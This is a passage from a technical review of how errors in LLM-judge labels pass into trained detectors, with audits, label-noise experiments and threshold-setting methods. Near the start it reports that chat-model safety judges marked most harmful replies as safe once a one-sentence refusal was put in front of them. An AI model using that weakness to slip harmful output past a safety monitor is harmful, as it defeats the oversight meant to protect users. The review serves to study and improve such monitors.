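Qwen2.5-7B has the highest precision of the four, at 94%, but would be a very poor source of silver labels. If its misses were uniform, no case could have a silver probability above 0.18, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would flag nothing. Labels from Phi-3.5-mini would raise the cutoff on p from 0.5 to about 0.72. The trained classifier, by contrast, makes the kind of errors that conservative labels are supposed to have.

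Gao did not tune the instruction given to the chat models, and says that its wording may have caused some of the misses. The chat models also seem to miss harmful replies because they give a lot of weight to how a reply opens. In another experiment, Gao put a one-sentence refusal in front of harmful replies that each judge had correctly flagged, and left the rest of the text unchanged. The three chat models then marked between 39% and 88% of these replies as safe, though the figures for the two Qwen models rest on only 47 and 16 replies. The trained classifier marked 0.4% as safe. A detector trained on the chat models' labels could learn that any reply that begins with a refusal is safe.

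### When the judge answers a different question

In the most detailed audit, *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) from the University of Helsinki argue that many over-flags come from the judge's instructions. Hallucination benchmarks usually supply a short reference answer for each question, and a judge can compare a longer answer with it in two ways.

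Let A be the answer, made up of separate claims c, and let R be the reference. Write R ⊨ c if the reference supports the claim, R ⊭ c if it does not, and R ⊨ ¬c if it contradicts the claim. Valjakka and colleagues define two labels, each equal to 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise:

- *Reference faithfulness*: y_faith = 1 if A contains any claim c with R ⊭ c.
- *Factual correctness*: y_fact = 1 if A contains any claim c with R ⊨ ¬c, or any specific, checkable claim that is false.

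The labels differ when a correct answer adds a true detail that is not in the reference. One question asks which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference is "Melbourne". A model answered that it flows through Melbourne, the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. The reference does not mention Victoria, so y_faith is 1, but the answer is true, so y_fact is 0.

The direction of the errors also follows from the definitions. An accurate reference supports neither false claims nor claims that it contradicts, so every answer with y_fact = 1 also has y_faith = 1. A judge that tested perfectly for support would therefore miss no false answers, and its only errors would be flagging correct answers that say more than the reference. Its labels would be conservative in effect because it applied a different definition, not because it was in doubt.

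To test this on real judges, Valjakka and colleagues had three small open models each answer 300 questions from three benchmarks. A human annotator labeled all 900 answers for factual correctness, consulting outside sources when the reference did not settle the matter, and found 401 hallucinated and 499 correct. A second annotator independently labeled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271 (90%).

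Seven judges then labeled the answers with different prompts. The *support prompt* defines a hallucination as any claim that the reference does not support or that it contradicts, and tells the judge not to use outside knowledge. The *correctness prompt* says that a detail's absence from the reference is no contradiction, and tells the judge to flag only contradictions and specific false details. Adding up the published counts for the three answering models gives these rates:

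| Judge | Over-flags, support prompt | Misses, support prompt | Over-flags, correctness prompt | Misses, correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 1% | 15% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51% | 4% | 12% | 16% |
| GPT-5-nano | 34% | 12% | 13% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 11% | 11% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56% | 12% | 19% | 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36% | 15% | 10% | 34% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43% | 27% | 5% | 65% |

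With the support prompt, every judge flagged correct answers more often than it missed incorrect ones. Three of them flagged more than half of the correct answers. If those errors were uniform, a detector trained on their labels and using a threshold of 0.5 would flag every case. GPT-5.4 did worst on Mistral-7B's answers, which tended to be longer, flagging 144 of the 147 correct ones.

The correctness prompt reduced over-flags but increased misses for all seven judges. In the thousand-run example, with 80 bad cases and 920 good ones, GPT-5.4's rates would give about 702 over-flags and one miss with the support prompt, and 140 over-flags and nine misses with the correctness prompt, which is clearly a good trade. Claude Opus 4.7 would go from 155 over-flags and nine misses to 100 and twelve. That trade is less clearly good, because a miss does more harm than an over-flag when anomalies are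 rare.

The change badly hurt Llama-3-8B's performance, and it then missed 65% of the hallucinations. It and every other judge had passed a test of six simple made-up cases with the correctness prompt, so following the rule on easy examples did not predict its errors on real answers.

A stronger model does not necessarily over-flag less. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were the two most capable judges in the study, but with the same support prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 76% of the correct answers and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 17%. Valjakka and colleagues do not identify the cause. GPT-5.4 may have followed the instruction more literally, and could therefore be the better judge of support. The audit has no human labels for support, so it cannot show which model judges support better. In a task such as summarizing a document, where the answer should stay within its source, many of these over-flags would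 be correct.

### Changing the question and removing the extra detail

The two prompts also differ in form. The correctness prompt is longer, with explicit rules and a series of yes-or-no steps, and these could have helped regardless of the definition. Valjakka and colleagues therefore wrote a short version of the correctness prompt and a structured version of the support prompt, and ran all four with GPT-5-mini on the 900 answers:

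| Definition in the prompt | Form | Over-flags, of 499 | Misses, of 401 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Short | 266 | 13 |
| Support | Structured | 317 | 15 |
| Correctness | Short | 60 | 67 |
| Correctness | Structured | 56 | 60 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the definition. The extra structure made little difference to the correctness prompt and made the support prompt over-flag more. So more careful instructions can make labels worse when they spell out the wrong criterion.

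In a further experiment, Valjakka and colleagues kept the support prompt but changed the answers. They had another model cut 140 answers that both annotators had called correct down to the core answer, without adding or rewording anything. Human checkers rejected two of the shortened versions. Across the other 138, the average length fell from 48 words to 16, and GPT-5-mini's over-flag rate fell from 53% to 23%. The judge cleared 45 answers that it had flagged before and newly flagged only 4. The extra detail therefore caused more than half of the over-flags, but the judge still flagged 23% of the bare, correct answers, so detail was not the only cause.

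Labeling methods that don't use an LLM also err more in one direction than the other. A model trained to decide whether one text implies another flagged 94% of the correct answers, because it tests only for support. ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference, erred more by missing hallucinations. With thresholds chosen to agree with the human labels, it missed 49% of the hallucinations and flagged 13% of the correct answers.

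### What the errors have in common

Language-model judges do not err in a consistent direction across the audits, and even a single model can vary. GPT-5 mini over-flagged 8.5% and missed 0.5% on TruthfulQA in Fujikawa and Sato's procedure, and over-flagged 51% and missed 4% with the Helsinki support prompt. With the correctness prompt, however, its miss rate (16%) was higher than its over-flagging rate (12%). A developer therefore has to measure the direction of error for the particular judge, prompt and task, and measure it again after changing any of them.

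The human labels limit how precise such measurements can be. The two Helsinki annotators disagreed on about 10% of the answers they both labeled. With the correctness prompt, GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed with the main annotator on 12% to 14% of all answers. A second person would probably have sided with the judge in some of these disagreements. Differences between annotators cannot explain most of GPT-5.4's 381 over-flags with the support prompt.

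The over-flags also fall on recognizable types of answers. In the TruthfulQA audit they were mostly hedged or incomplete answers, and in the Helsinki audit many were answers with extra detail. Even with the better prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the main annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (word fragments), but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Part of this gap reflects real difficulty, since longer answers contain more claims to check. The second annotator also agreed with the main annotator somewhat less often on the longest answers, which had been cut off at the length limit.

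A small text model can quickly learn to recognize length, hedging and an apologetic opening, so systematic error, the less favorable case in the theory, is the more likely one for these judges. At an over-flag rate of 53%, most correct answers with extra detail are labeled "hallucinated", so a detector that recognizes such answers will learn to flag them. The over-flag rate for the shortened answers is 23%, so the detector would learn to pass them as long as fewer than about 35% of answers of that kind were really false.

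Few of the audits report errors by kind of case, but those that do show large differences. The shortcut panel over-flagged 10% of clean solutions in physics and 25% in chemistry. GPT-5.4 with the support prompt over-flagged 66% of one model's correct answers and 98% of another's.

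## Experiments with detectors trained on flawed labels

The most direct test of whether detectors learn their judges' errors is to train one detector several times on the same cases, varying only the errors in the labels, and score each version against the same human labels.

### TRIVIA+ and its four sets of wrong labels

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on TRIVIA+. This dataset contains 3,224 answers that three language models gave to questions about a supplied text. The detector has to flag any answer with a claim that the text doesn't support. Annotators labeled the answers sentence by sentence, with up to six votes each, and found 1,123 unfaithful answers (35%). The task is hard for people too, and during training a single annotator was right only about 77% of the time.

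Chen and colleagues then made four flawed sets of training labels:

- *Judge labels*: a commercial language model compared each answer with the text. Its verdict was wrong on 25% of answers.
- *Dissenting worker*: they picked annotators at random and restored every label on which the others had outvoted them, until 15% of the labels were wrong.
- *Dissenting label*: they restored outvoted labels at random, whoever had given them, again up to 15%.
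- *Random flips*: they switched 15% of the labels at random.

The second and third sets imitate human error. Annotators probably disagree most on hard cases, so these errors depend on an answer's content, as a judge's errors do.

The paper doesn't report whether the judge mostly over-flags or misses, but this can be worked out from its other figures. One baseline detector is a judge with the same accuracy (74.9%), 60% precision and 82% recall. It therefore flagged about 29% of the faithful answers and missed 18% of the unfaithful ones, or about three over-flags for every miss. These labels err towards flagging, but they miss far more unfaithful answers than conservative labels ideally would.

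Chen and colleagues used Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, as the detector and fine-tuned it separately on each set. The last two columns below are calculated from the published scores and the share of unfaithful answers.

| Training labels | Wrong labels | F1 | Accuracy | Recall | False alarms on faithful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 0.663 | 72.7% | 77% | 30% |
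| Judge | 25% | 0.643 | 70.1% | 78% | 34% |
| Dissenting worker | 15% | 0.638 | 69.8% | 77% | 34% |
| Dissenting label | 15% | 0.632 | 68.4% | 78% | 37% |
| Random flips | 15% | 0.631 | 73.2% | 66% | 23% |
| *The judge itself* | – | 0.694 | 74.9% | 82% | 29% |

Training on the judge's labels lowered the detector's F1 by only 0.020, the smallest drop of the four, even though those labels contained the most errors. Recall was about the same as after training on human labels, which fits the prediction that labels that flag too much preserve recall. The results fit the discounting prediction less well. The detector raised false alarms on 34% of faithful answers, compared with the judge's 29%, and it also missed a larger share of unfaithful answers than the judge did.

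The machine-made labels are probably not the main reason the detector trailed the judge, because it also trailed when trained on human labels. With human labels, it slightly beat the judge on texts under 1,000 characters (an F1 of 0.725 against 0.712) but fell far behind on texts over 5,000 (0.504 against 0.621). Chen and colleagues had dropped the longest 16% of the training examples.

The differences between the four sets are also too small to rank them. The test set has 645 answers, so chance alone can easily move an accuracy figure by two points. According to the paper's introduction, content-dependent errors do significant harm, "as opposed to random" ones, but the results section reports no significant difference between the two, and the figures support the results section.

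Chen and colleagues chose each detector's threshold to maximize F1 on the test set, which they acknowledge makes the scores optimistic. Setting a new threshold for each detector also hides the effect that theory predicts for uniform errors, which is to shift what a fixed threshold means. The random-flip detector's low recall and low false-alarm rate may only reflect where its best threshold fell. A developer who left the threshold at 0.5 could get quite different error rates from the same training labels.

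### Random errors and errors with a pattern

An older experiment, reported in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022), found a much larger gap. The researchers trained BERT, an early and fairly small language model, to sort texts by topic. When they replaced 70% of the labels in an English news collection at random, accuracy fell by only about 10%. For news in Hausa, a West African language, they used labels generated from word lists. For example, an article that named an African country or capital got the label "Africa". Half of these labels were wrong, and accuracy fell by up to 35% compared with training on correct labels.

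BERT resists random errors partly because the correct topic remains the most common label for every kind of article. The English collection has four topics, so when 70% of the labels are wrong and spread evenly, each wrong topic gets about 23% while the correct one keeps 30%. An anomaly detector that chooses only between "normal" and "anomalous" lacks this protection, and flipping 70% of its labels would train it to predict the reverse of the truth. The two collections also differ in size, with 108,000 training articles in English and 2,045 in Hausa, so the type of error may not explain the whole gap.

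Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues got better evidence by recording the *loss* on each training example, which measures how badly the model's prediction fits the label. Under random errors, the wrong labels had clearly higher losses than the right ones when training stopped. Under the word-list errors, the losses overlapped much more, because BERT was fitting right and wrong labels at similar rates. The word lists had created a pattern that was about as easy to learn as the real topics, and a detector would learn a judge's mistakes in the same way.

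It also helps explain why special training methods did little. In *co-teaching*, for example, two networks select low-loss examples for each other, on the assumption that wrongly labeled examples have high losses. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues tried four methods. The best beat ordinary training by less than 4% under random errors and less than 1.5% under word-list errors, and some did worse. Stopping early did matter, because BERT reached its best accuracy and then began to memorize the wrong labels, after which its accuracy dropped sharply. A validation set with equally flawed labels was often good enough to find the stopping point.

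### Over-flags compared with misses

The case for conservative labels assumes that over-flagging is a milder error than missing anomalies, but neither experiment so far varies the two errors separately. Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*, using anomaly detectors on tabular data. They started from known labels, then relabeled normal cases as anomalies in some runs and anomalies as normal in others. Most detectors lost performance faster when the errors were over-flags. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how well a detector ranks anomalies above normal cases over all thresholds.

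Yao and colleagues attribute this to how such detectors learn. Many of them learn what anomalies look like from the few labeled examples, so normal cases wrongly labeled as anomalies directly distort what they learn. The same methods already allow for some anomalies among the unlabeled cases, so a few more do little harm.

When anomalies are rare, equal rates of over-flagging and missing produce far more over-flags than misses, so a single miss may still do more harm than a single over-flag. But a developer can't justify a high over-flag rate just because each over-flag does little harm.

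Removing suspicious labels helped some detectors and hurt others. Yao and colleagues used Cleanlab, which looks for labels likely to be wrong. When the labels flagged too much, the two detectors that gained most from Cleanlab scored 8 and 10 percentage points higher, but TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables that tolerates errors well, scored 3 points lower. Yao and colleagues suggest that Cleanlab also removed difficult but correctly labeled examples that a robust model can use.

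Their errors were artificial. A medical study comes closer to a judge that flags when in doubt. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *GreenRFM*, had a language model read radiology reports and mark each finding as present, absent or uncertain. An image model then learned to detect the findings from the scans. In one test, they changed every uncertain label in the same way and measured the AUC, the chance that the detector scores a scan with a finding above one without it:

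| Treatment of uncertain labels | AUC |
|---|---|
| Unaltered training labels | 0.856 |
| All changed to "absent" | 0.828 |
| All changed to "present" | 0.785 |
| Changed at random | 0.770 |

Labeling every uncertain finding "present" lowered AUC by 7 points, and labeling every one "absent" lowered it by 3. Because AUC depends only on the ranking, raising the threshold can't recover this loss. These results don't fairly compare over-flags with misses, though. If most of the uncertain findings were really absent, labeling them all "present" created more errors. In a separate comparison, the paper's usual method, which leaves uncertain labels out of training, kept AUC at 0.860 or above, so a developer whose judge can answer "uncertain" may not need to convert those answers to either label.

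Li and colleagues also found that an image model trained on the language model's labels did slightly better than one trained on curated labels, with an AUC of 0.874 against 0.858. But those silver labels did not flag too much. A radiologist who checked 565 of them found only three clear false positives. (Li and colleagues call the remaining errors "conservative", by which they mean that the language model hesitated to claim a finding.)

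Other experiments cover only part of the question. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) tests false positives and false negatives separately in the training labels of a text classifier. The classifier sorts messages into many categories, however, so a false positive for one category is also a miss for another. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) covers a detector of short-lived events in the night sky, but injects only misses. No published experiment appears to train a text detector on equal numbers of a judge's over-flags and misses and then score it on human labels, so the claim that a judge's over-flags harm a detector less than the judge's misses do has so far rested on theory.

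### Scoring the detector and the judge together

If a detector is right and its judge wrong on w of n cases, and the reverse holds on l cases, then

detector's accuracy − judge's accuracy = (w − l) / n

On TRIVIA+, l exceeded w by about 31 of the 645 answers. The car-advert detector in *Auto-Features* also scored below its judge.

da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, had more success. They wanted small detectors of harmful prompts that could run without a graphics processor. They compared several candidate judges and chose Llama Guard 3 8B, an open safety model, which had both the best F1 and the lowest false-alarm rate. It labeled about 97,000 prompts, and the main detectors trained on about 75,000 of them. The test set has 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts. Its labels come from existing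 benchmarks, which the authors converted to their own categories without checking the result against new human judgments. Every model used a threshold of 0.5. The last column applies the precision formula at a prevalence of 8%.

| Model | Recall on harmful prompts | False alarms on harmless prompts | Precision if 8% of prompts are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (judge) | 73.6% | 4.8% | 57% |
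| Qwen2.5-0.5B (detector) | 70.8% | 3.8% | 62% |
| DistilBERT (detector) | 77.1% | 10.3% | 39% |

Neither detector beat the judge on both kinds of error. Qwen raised fewer false alarms than the judge but missed more, while DistilBERT did the reverse. Qwen's lower false-alarm rate reflects a difference of only six prompts out of 600, and its confidence interval overlaps the judge's. The intervals separate Qwen only from a smaller version of Llama Guard, which served as a backup judge for a few rows, although the authors call the reduction in false alarms a genuine win. Qwen's loss of recall is better established because it rests on 163 additional misses.

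Which model is more accurate overall depends on the share of prompts that are harmful. DistilBERT classifies more of the test set correctly than the judge does, but 91% of the test prompts are harmful. Its advantage disappears when fewer than about 61% are harmful, as is surely true of the prompts most services receive.

Some of these differences come from the training method. Because the harmful categories were rare, da Cruz Filho and colleagues gave them extra weight. When they removed the weighting from another small detector, its false alarms fell from 16.7% to 9.0%, but its recall fell from 48.7% to 26.0%. A detector can therefore flag more or less than its judge without having learned which of the judge's labels were wrong.

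This judge also erred mostly by missing harmful prompts, so the study provides little evidence about labels that flag too much. It may show that detectors inherit a judge's misses. The judge and the detectors all had a recall of only about 14% on harmful advice. The authors attribute this to the definition of the category, because models of very different sizes failed in the same way. But all of the detectors learned from one judge, and inheriting its misses would produce the same pattern.

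### A lead that depends on thresholds

In *Not in My Backyard*, Karr, Herbst and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to recognize attitudes in posts, news and council meetings about homelessness. Three annotators labeled 1,698 texts with 16 overlapping categories, and GPT-4.1 labeled another 48,389. The best detector, ModernBERT, had a macro-F1 (the equally weighted average of F1 over the categories) of 25.5 when trained on part of the human-labeled set and 35.2 when trained on GPT-4.1's labels. The larger set of flawed labels thus produced better detectors than the small set of good ones, but only for some models. The older BERT gained 3.5 points from the switch, and a related model, RoBERTa, lost half a point.

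GPT-4.1 itself scored 43.5 with the type of prompt used for the labeling, well above ModernBERT. But on micro-F1, which pools all decisions so that common categories count most, ModernBERT scored 67.7 and GPT-4.1 scored 65.2.

ModernBERT's 2.4-point lead over GPT-4.1 may come from its thresholds. Karr and colleagues used half of the gold set to choose a threshold for each category and scored ModernBERT on the other half. GPT-4.1 gave yes-or-no answers and had no thresholds to tune. Tuning might account for a gain of this size, so the study doesn't establish that ModernBERT learned to correct its judge's errors.

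After the same tuning, ModernBERT did not inherit GPT-4.1's over-flagging on the label "not in my backyard", which marks opposition to housing or shelters nearby. People gave this label to 2.5% of the texts, and GPT-4.1's rate was about 4 percentage points higher, but the tuned ModernBERT used it as often as people did. This result is an exception to Karr and colleagues' warning that distillation "inherits teacher bias".

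A detector can flag the right number of texts and still flag some of the wrong ones, and the test half had only about 20 texts with this label. Karr and colleagues examined texts that at least three of six language models had falsely flagged as "not in my backyard". Of these, 33% contained a question mark, compared with 10% of the texts that all six models had correctly left unflagged. The falsely flagged texts also mentioned housing or homelessness more often. ModernBERT could easily have learned both cues from GPT-4.1's labels, but the published results don't show whether its remaining errors follow this pattern.

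### When the study cannot tell

The most severe over-flagging occurred in a study of song lyrics. In *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics*, Smith, Ho and Laux (2026) trained one detector for each of four psychological themes. Each detector had 1,000 lyrics with silver labels, half of them positive, for training and internal testing. They then tested the detectors on 1,572 lyrics with human-validated labels, in which the themes occurred at their natural frequencies. The false-alarm rates here are calculated from the other figures.

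| Theme | Prevalence | Precision | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking recognition | 14% | 0.207 | 0.886 | 55% |
| Self-esteem | 32% | 0.524 | 0.559 | 24% |
| Self-control | 42% | 0.447 | 0.928 | 82% |
| Seeking belonging | 63% | 0.679 | 0.969 | 79% |

The detector for seeking recognition flagged about 60% of all lyrics, although only 14% contained the theme, so its high recall is less impressive than it looks. The self-control detector did even worse relative to chance. Its precision was 45%, compared with the 42% that would result from flagging every lyric.

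The balanced training data probably accounts for part of this. Balanced accuracy, which is 100% minus the balanced error, helps estimate how much because it doesn't change with prevalence. For seeking recognition, it was 68.5% on the internal test with silver labels and 67% on the human-validated lyrics. That detector separates the two classes about equally well on both sets, so a higher threshold might balance recall and precision more usefully. For self-control, balanced accuracy fell from 70% to 55%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The silver labels for that theme may have measured something different from what people had in mind, although the low threshold also contributes.

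Smith and colleagues didn't score the judge on the human-validated lyrics, so their results don't show whether the detectors were better or worse than the judge. The judge may have over-flagged as badly as the detectors did, or the training method may have added most of the false alarms.

In *Good Enough to Learn*, Bogdan, Cazacu and Vasilie (2025) trained a detector on vehicle logs of messages between a car's control units, where an anomaly is a late or missing message. The labels came from an existing program of hand-written rules, which they considered unreliable. They assumed that the program missed anomalies, so they didn't treat unflagged lines as normal. They first trained a language model to predict the next piece of a log, then trained it further to be less certain wherever the program had flagged a line. The finished detector flags lines that the model predicts poorly. The evaluation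 is a weakness, since they scored the detector only against the program's labels.

Measured against the rules' own labels, the detector had a recall of 60% and a precision of 90% on single lines. Bogdan and colleagues conclude that it can generalize "without blindly following the inconsistent behavior of the annotator". It did depart from the rules, passing 40% of the lines they had flagged, but those lines could be either the rules' false alarms or real anomalies that the detector missed. Similarly, the 10% of its flags that the rules didn't share could be anomalies that the rules had missed or new false alarms. Bogdan and colleagues also moved log lines by hand to simulate delays, and the model became less certain, as it should. But they ran that test before training the model on any of the rules' labels, so it doesn't show what the model learned from them.

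TRIVIA+ illustrates how misleading a score against the judge's labels can be. One of its detectors, a language-model judge with three worked examples added to the prompt, scored an F1 of 0.929 against the judge's labels and 0.692 against the human ones.

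## Setting the threshold with a small human-audited set

The threshold formulas given earlier need the judge's error rates and assume that its errors are uniform. A few hundred human labels can make both unnecessary. The developer has people label a sample of real cases, then compares their labels with the detector's scores to estimate how many anomalies and false alarms lie above any threshold. The developer can then choose a threshold without changing the detector.

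### From scores to a cut

The procedure starts with a score for each case. For a detector that answers in one word, the anomaly score can be one minus the probability of "normal", because the model assigns a probability to every permitted answer before it picks one. This score is more informative than the answer. Suppose a detector chooses between "normal" and five anomaly types, as Liu and colleagues' does, and gives "normal" a probability of 0.4 and two anomaly types 0.3 each. It answers "normal", the most likely single answer, although the anomaly types together have a probability of 0.6.

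In the first version of the OpenClawBench paper, Liu and colleagues planned to calibrate thresholds on their human-labeled runs. In the revision, they report no threshold sweep on human labels because their detectors return only a label, not a continuous score. They advise anyone with continuous scores to choose the threshold on runs outside the human-labeled set.

A score with few levels leaves few thresholds to choose from. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared language models with crowd raters on 1.25 million news comments. Claude Haiku 5.5, choosing from four answers, rated 22% of the comments toxic or very toxic, while the crowd rated 7.6% toxic. The only stricter threshold, counting just "very toxic", flagged 0.9% of the comments and found 6% of the toxic ones. A rating from 0 to 100 made it possible to set a threshold that flagged about as many comments as the crowd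 did.

Next, the developer draws a random sample from the stream that the detector will screen, leaving out anything used in training. People label the sample without seeing the scores. Suppose they label 400 runs and find 32 anomalies, a prevalence of 8%. The developer then counts what each cut would flag:

| Flag runs that score at least | Anomalies flagged, of 32 | Normal runs flagged, of 368 | Precision | Recall |
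|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14 | 2 | 88% | 44% |
| 0.8 | 22 | 6 | 79% | 69% |
| 0.7 | 27 | 12 | 69% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 26 | 54% | 94% |
| 0.3 | 31 | 48 | 39% | 97% |

The developer should set a target before looking at the table, then choose the threshold that meets it. If the target is a recall of at least 90% with as few false alarms as possible, the threshold is 0.5. If 80% recall is enough, a threshold of 0.7 more than halves the false alarms but misses three more anomalies. The right target depends on the consequences of misses and false alarms.

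The last step is to test the chosen threshold on human labels that weren't used to choose it. The threshold that does best on one sample probably does so partly by luck, and it will tend to do somewhat worse on the next. If the developer can't afford a second sample, they can split the first, but each half will then have only about 16 anomalies.

### What a few hundred labels can support

Only 32 of the 400 labeled runs are anomalies, and recall is estimated from those alone. Finding 30 of 32 gives a 95% confidence interval from 79% to 99%, so the detector could miss about one anomaly in five. Liu and colleagues' detector found 21 of 25 anomalies in their human-labeled runs, which gives an interval from 64% to 95%. Precision at the cut of 0.5 is estimated from 56 flagged runs and could be anywhere from about 40% to 67%. The false-alarm rate is known more precisely, at about 5% to 10%, because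 it is estimated from 368 normal runs.

A developer who wants to claim a recall of at least 90%, with 95% confidence, needs this many anomalies in the audit:

| Anomalies the detector misses | Anomalies needed | Random runs to label at 8% prevalence | Random runs to label at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | about 363 | about 2,900 |
| 1 | 46 | about 575 | about 4,600 |
| 2 | 61 | about 763 | about 6,100 |

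Labels on a few hundred randomly chosen runs can support a claim of 90% recall only if anomalies are fairly common and the detector catches every one in the sample. These labels can still rule out a bad threshold. If the detector had flagged half of the normal runs, 50 labels would have shown it.

### Cuts with a guaranteed error rate

Some methods build this uncertainty into the choice of cut. *Neyman–Pearson classification* sets a ceiling on one kind of error, to be met with a stated confidence, and then makes the other kind as rare as it can. To cap the miss rate at 10%, the developer sorts the n audited anomalies by score and puts the cut at the lowest score, or at the next lowest if n is large enough. If the cut leaves m of the n anomalies below it, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds 10% is at most

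P(X ≤ m), where X is binomial with n trials and probability 0.1

For m = 0 this is 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 29. The table above lists the same limits for m = 1 and m = 2. With only 32 anomalies, 95% confidence requires m = 0, so the cut drops to the score of the lowest-scoring anomaly, somewhere below 0.3. Of the 368 normal runs, 320 also score below 0.3, so the detector might flag many of them.

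*Conformal risk control*, a newer method, guarantees the average instead. For a miss rate, it allows any cut with

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.1

With 32 anomalies, m can be 2, which permits the cut of 0.5. This guarantees a miss rate of at most 10% on average over all the audits the developer might have drawn, but the rate for any one audit can be higher. With a cut at the third-lowest score among 32 anomalies, the true miss rate would exceed 10% in about 37% of audits.

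Both guarantees depend on future anomalies resembling the audited ones and on the human labels being right. They also cover anomalies only as a group, so a detector could meet the ceiling and still miss every example of a rare type. Neither rule as given here controls precision, which depends on prevalence and doesn't always rise with the threshold.

### The runs that nobody flagged

Having people review only the flagged runs adds little work, since someone has to read those anyway, but it measures only precision. It can't measure how many anomalies the detector missed, because those are all among the runs that passed. A detector that flagged only the ten most blatant of 80 anomalies would get a perfect score in such an audit.

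A judge may have missed anomalies even when an audit finds none among the runs that the judge passed. Suppose an audit of 300 random runs finds 25 anomalies, all among the 45 runs that the judge flagged and none among the 255 that it passed. The judge's recall in this sample is 100%. However, if 1.2% of all passed runs were anomalies, a random sample of 255 would still contain none about one time in twenty. The judge would then miss about three anomalies for every 25 it caught, and the recall of its labels would be near 89%.

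Developers often label a larger share of the flagged runs than of the passed ones, because anomalies are concentrated there. This is a sensible use of the budget as long as they weight the results. Say a detector flags 1,400 of 10,000 runs, and people label 150 of the flagged runs and 250 of the passed ones:

| | Runs | Labeled | Anomalies found | Runs that each label stands for | Estimated anomalies |
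|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,400 | 150 | 84 | 9.3 | 784 |
| Passed | 8,600 | 250 | 2 | 34.4 | 69 |

The weighted recall is 784 out of 853, or 92%. Without the weights it would be 84 out of 86, or 98%, because each missed anomaly would count for far too little. Most of the uncertainty comes from the two misses. A confidence interval for 2 in 250 runs from 8 to 246 missed anomalies, so recall could be as low as 76% or as high as 99%. The developer uses the same weights at every threshold when building a table like the one above.

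Dividing the passed runs further, by score or by kind of run, can put more labels where misses are likely. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe GLIDE, an open-source library that offers several ways to draw such a sample. One is *Neyman allocation*, which gives each group a number of labels proportional to its size times the spread of the judge's verdicts in it. This can leave misses unfound, because a kind of run that the judge never flags has no spread in its verdicts and so gets no labels. Another option is to give cases a higher probability of being labeled when the judge is less sure about them, then weight each label by one over that probability. Here too, a case that the judge passes with full confidence needs some chance of selection. Yue and Vance's sampling method reserves at least a tenth of the labels in each round for uniformly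 random draws, which is a reasonable safeguard for a detector audit as well.

### Thresholds, probabilities and prevalence

The same human labels can serve three purposes that are easy to confuse. Moving the threshold changes which cases the detector flags. Calibration changes the scores so that they match probabilities. Prevalence correction changes only the estimate of how common anomalies are.

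The 400 labeled runs show why a detector might need calibration. Of the 17 runs that score from 0.5 up to 0.7, three are anomalies, or 18%. In the next band, up to 0.8, it is 45%, then 67%, then 88% at the top. The scores in the middle are far too high, as one would expect after training on labels that flag too much. *Platt scaling* corrects this with a smooth curve,

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(As + B)))

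where s is the score and the developer fits A and B to the human labels. *Isotonic regression* fits a staircase instead, merging neighboring scores wherever the observed share of anomalies would otherwise fall as the score rises. Platt scaling has only two numbers to estimate and so suits small samples better, while isotonic regression can follow a more irregular shape.

Platt scaling keeps the cases in the same order as long as A is positive, and isotonic regression does too, apart from ties. Calibration therefore can't improve on the trade-off between precision and recall given by the best cut on the raw scores. It helps when someone needs the probability itself, for instance to calculate a threshold from costs. The labels must come from humans, because a detector calibrated on silver labels will estimate the probability that the judge would flag a case.

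Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, tested both methods on 19 datasets. The benefit began with a few dozen calibration examples and leveled off in the hundreds. However, they measured how well the calibrated models helped find wrong training labels. An anomaly detector probably needs more calibration examples, because at 8% prevalence, a hundred randomly chosen examples include only about eight anomalies.

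Prevalence correction starts from the share of cases that a judge or detector flags, F. As before, write p for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate. Then F = rp + f(1 − p), and solving for p gives the formula that the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (F − f) / (r − f)

The judge flags 14.4% of the thousand runs, with full recall and a false-alarm rate of 7.0%. The formula correctly gives the share of anomalous runs as (14.4% − 7.0%) / 93.0%, or 8%, but it doesn't identify which 64 of the 144 flags are wrong.

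*Prediction-powered inference* reaches the same goal without estimating r and f separately. It takes the judge's flag rate over the whole pool and adds the average of the human label minus the judge's label on a random sample, where a flag counts as 1 and a pass as 0. If people label 100 of the thousand runs and find six over-flags and no misses, the estimate is 14.4% − 6%, or 8.4%. A poor judge widens the confidence interval but doesn't bias the estimate.

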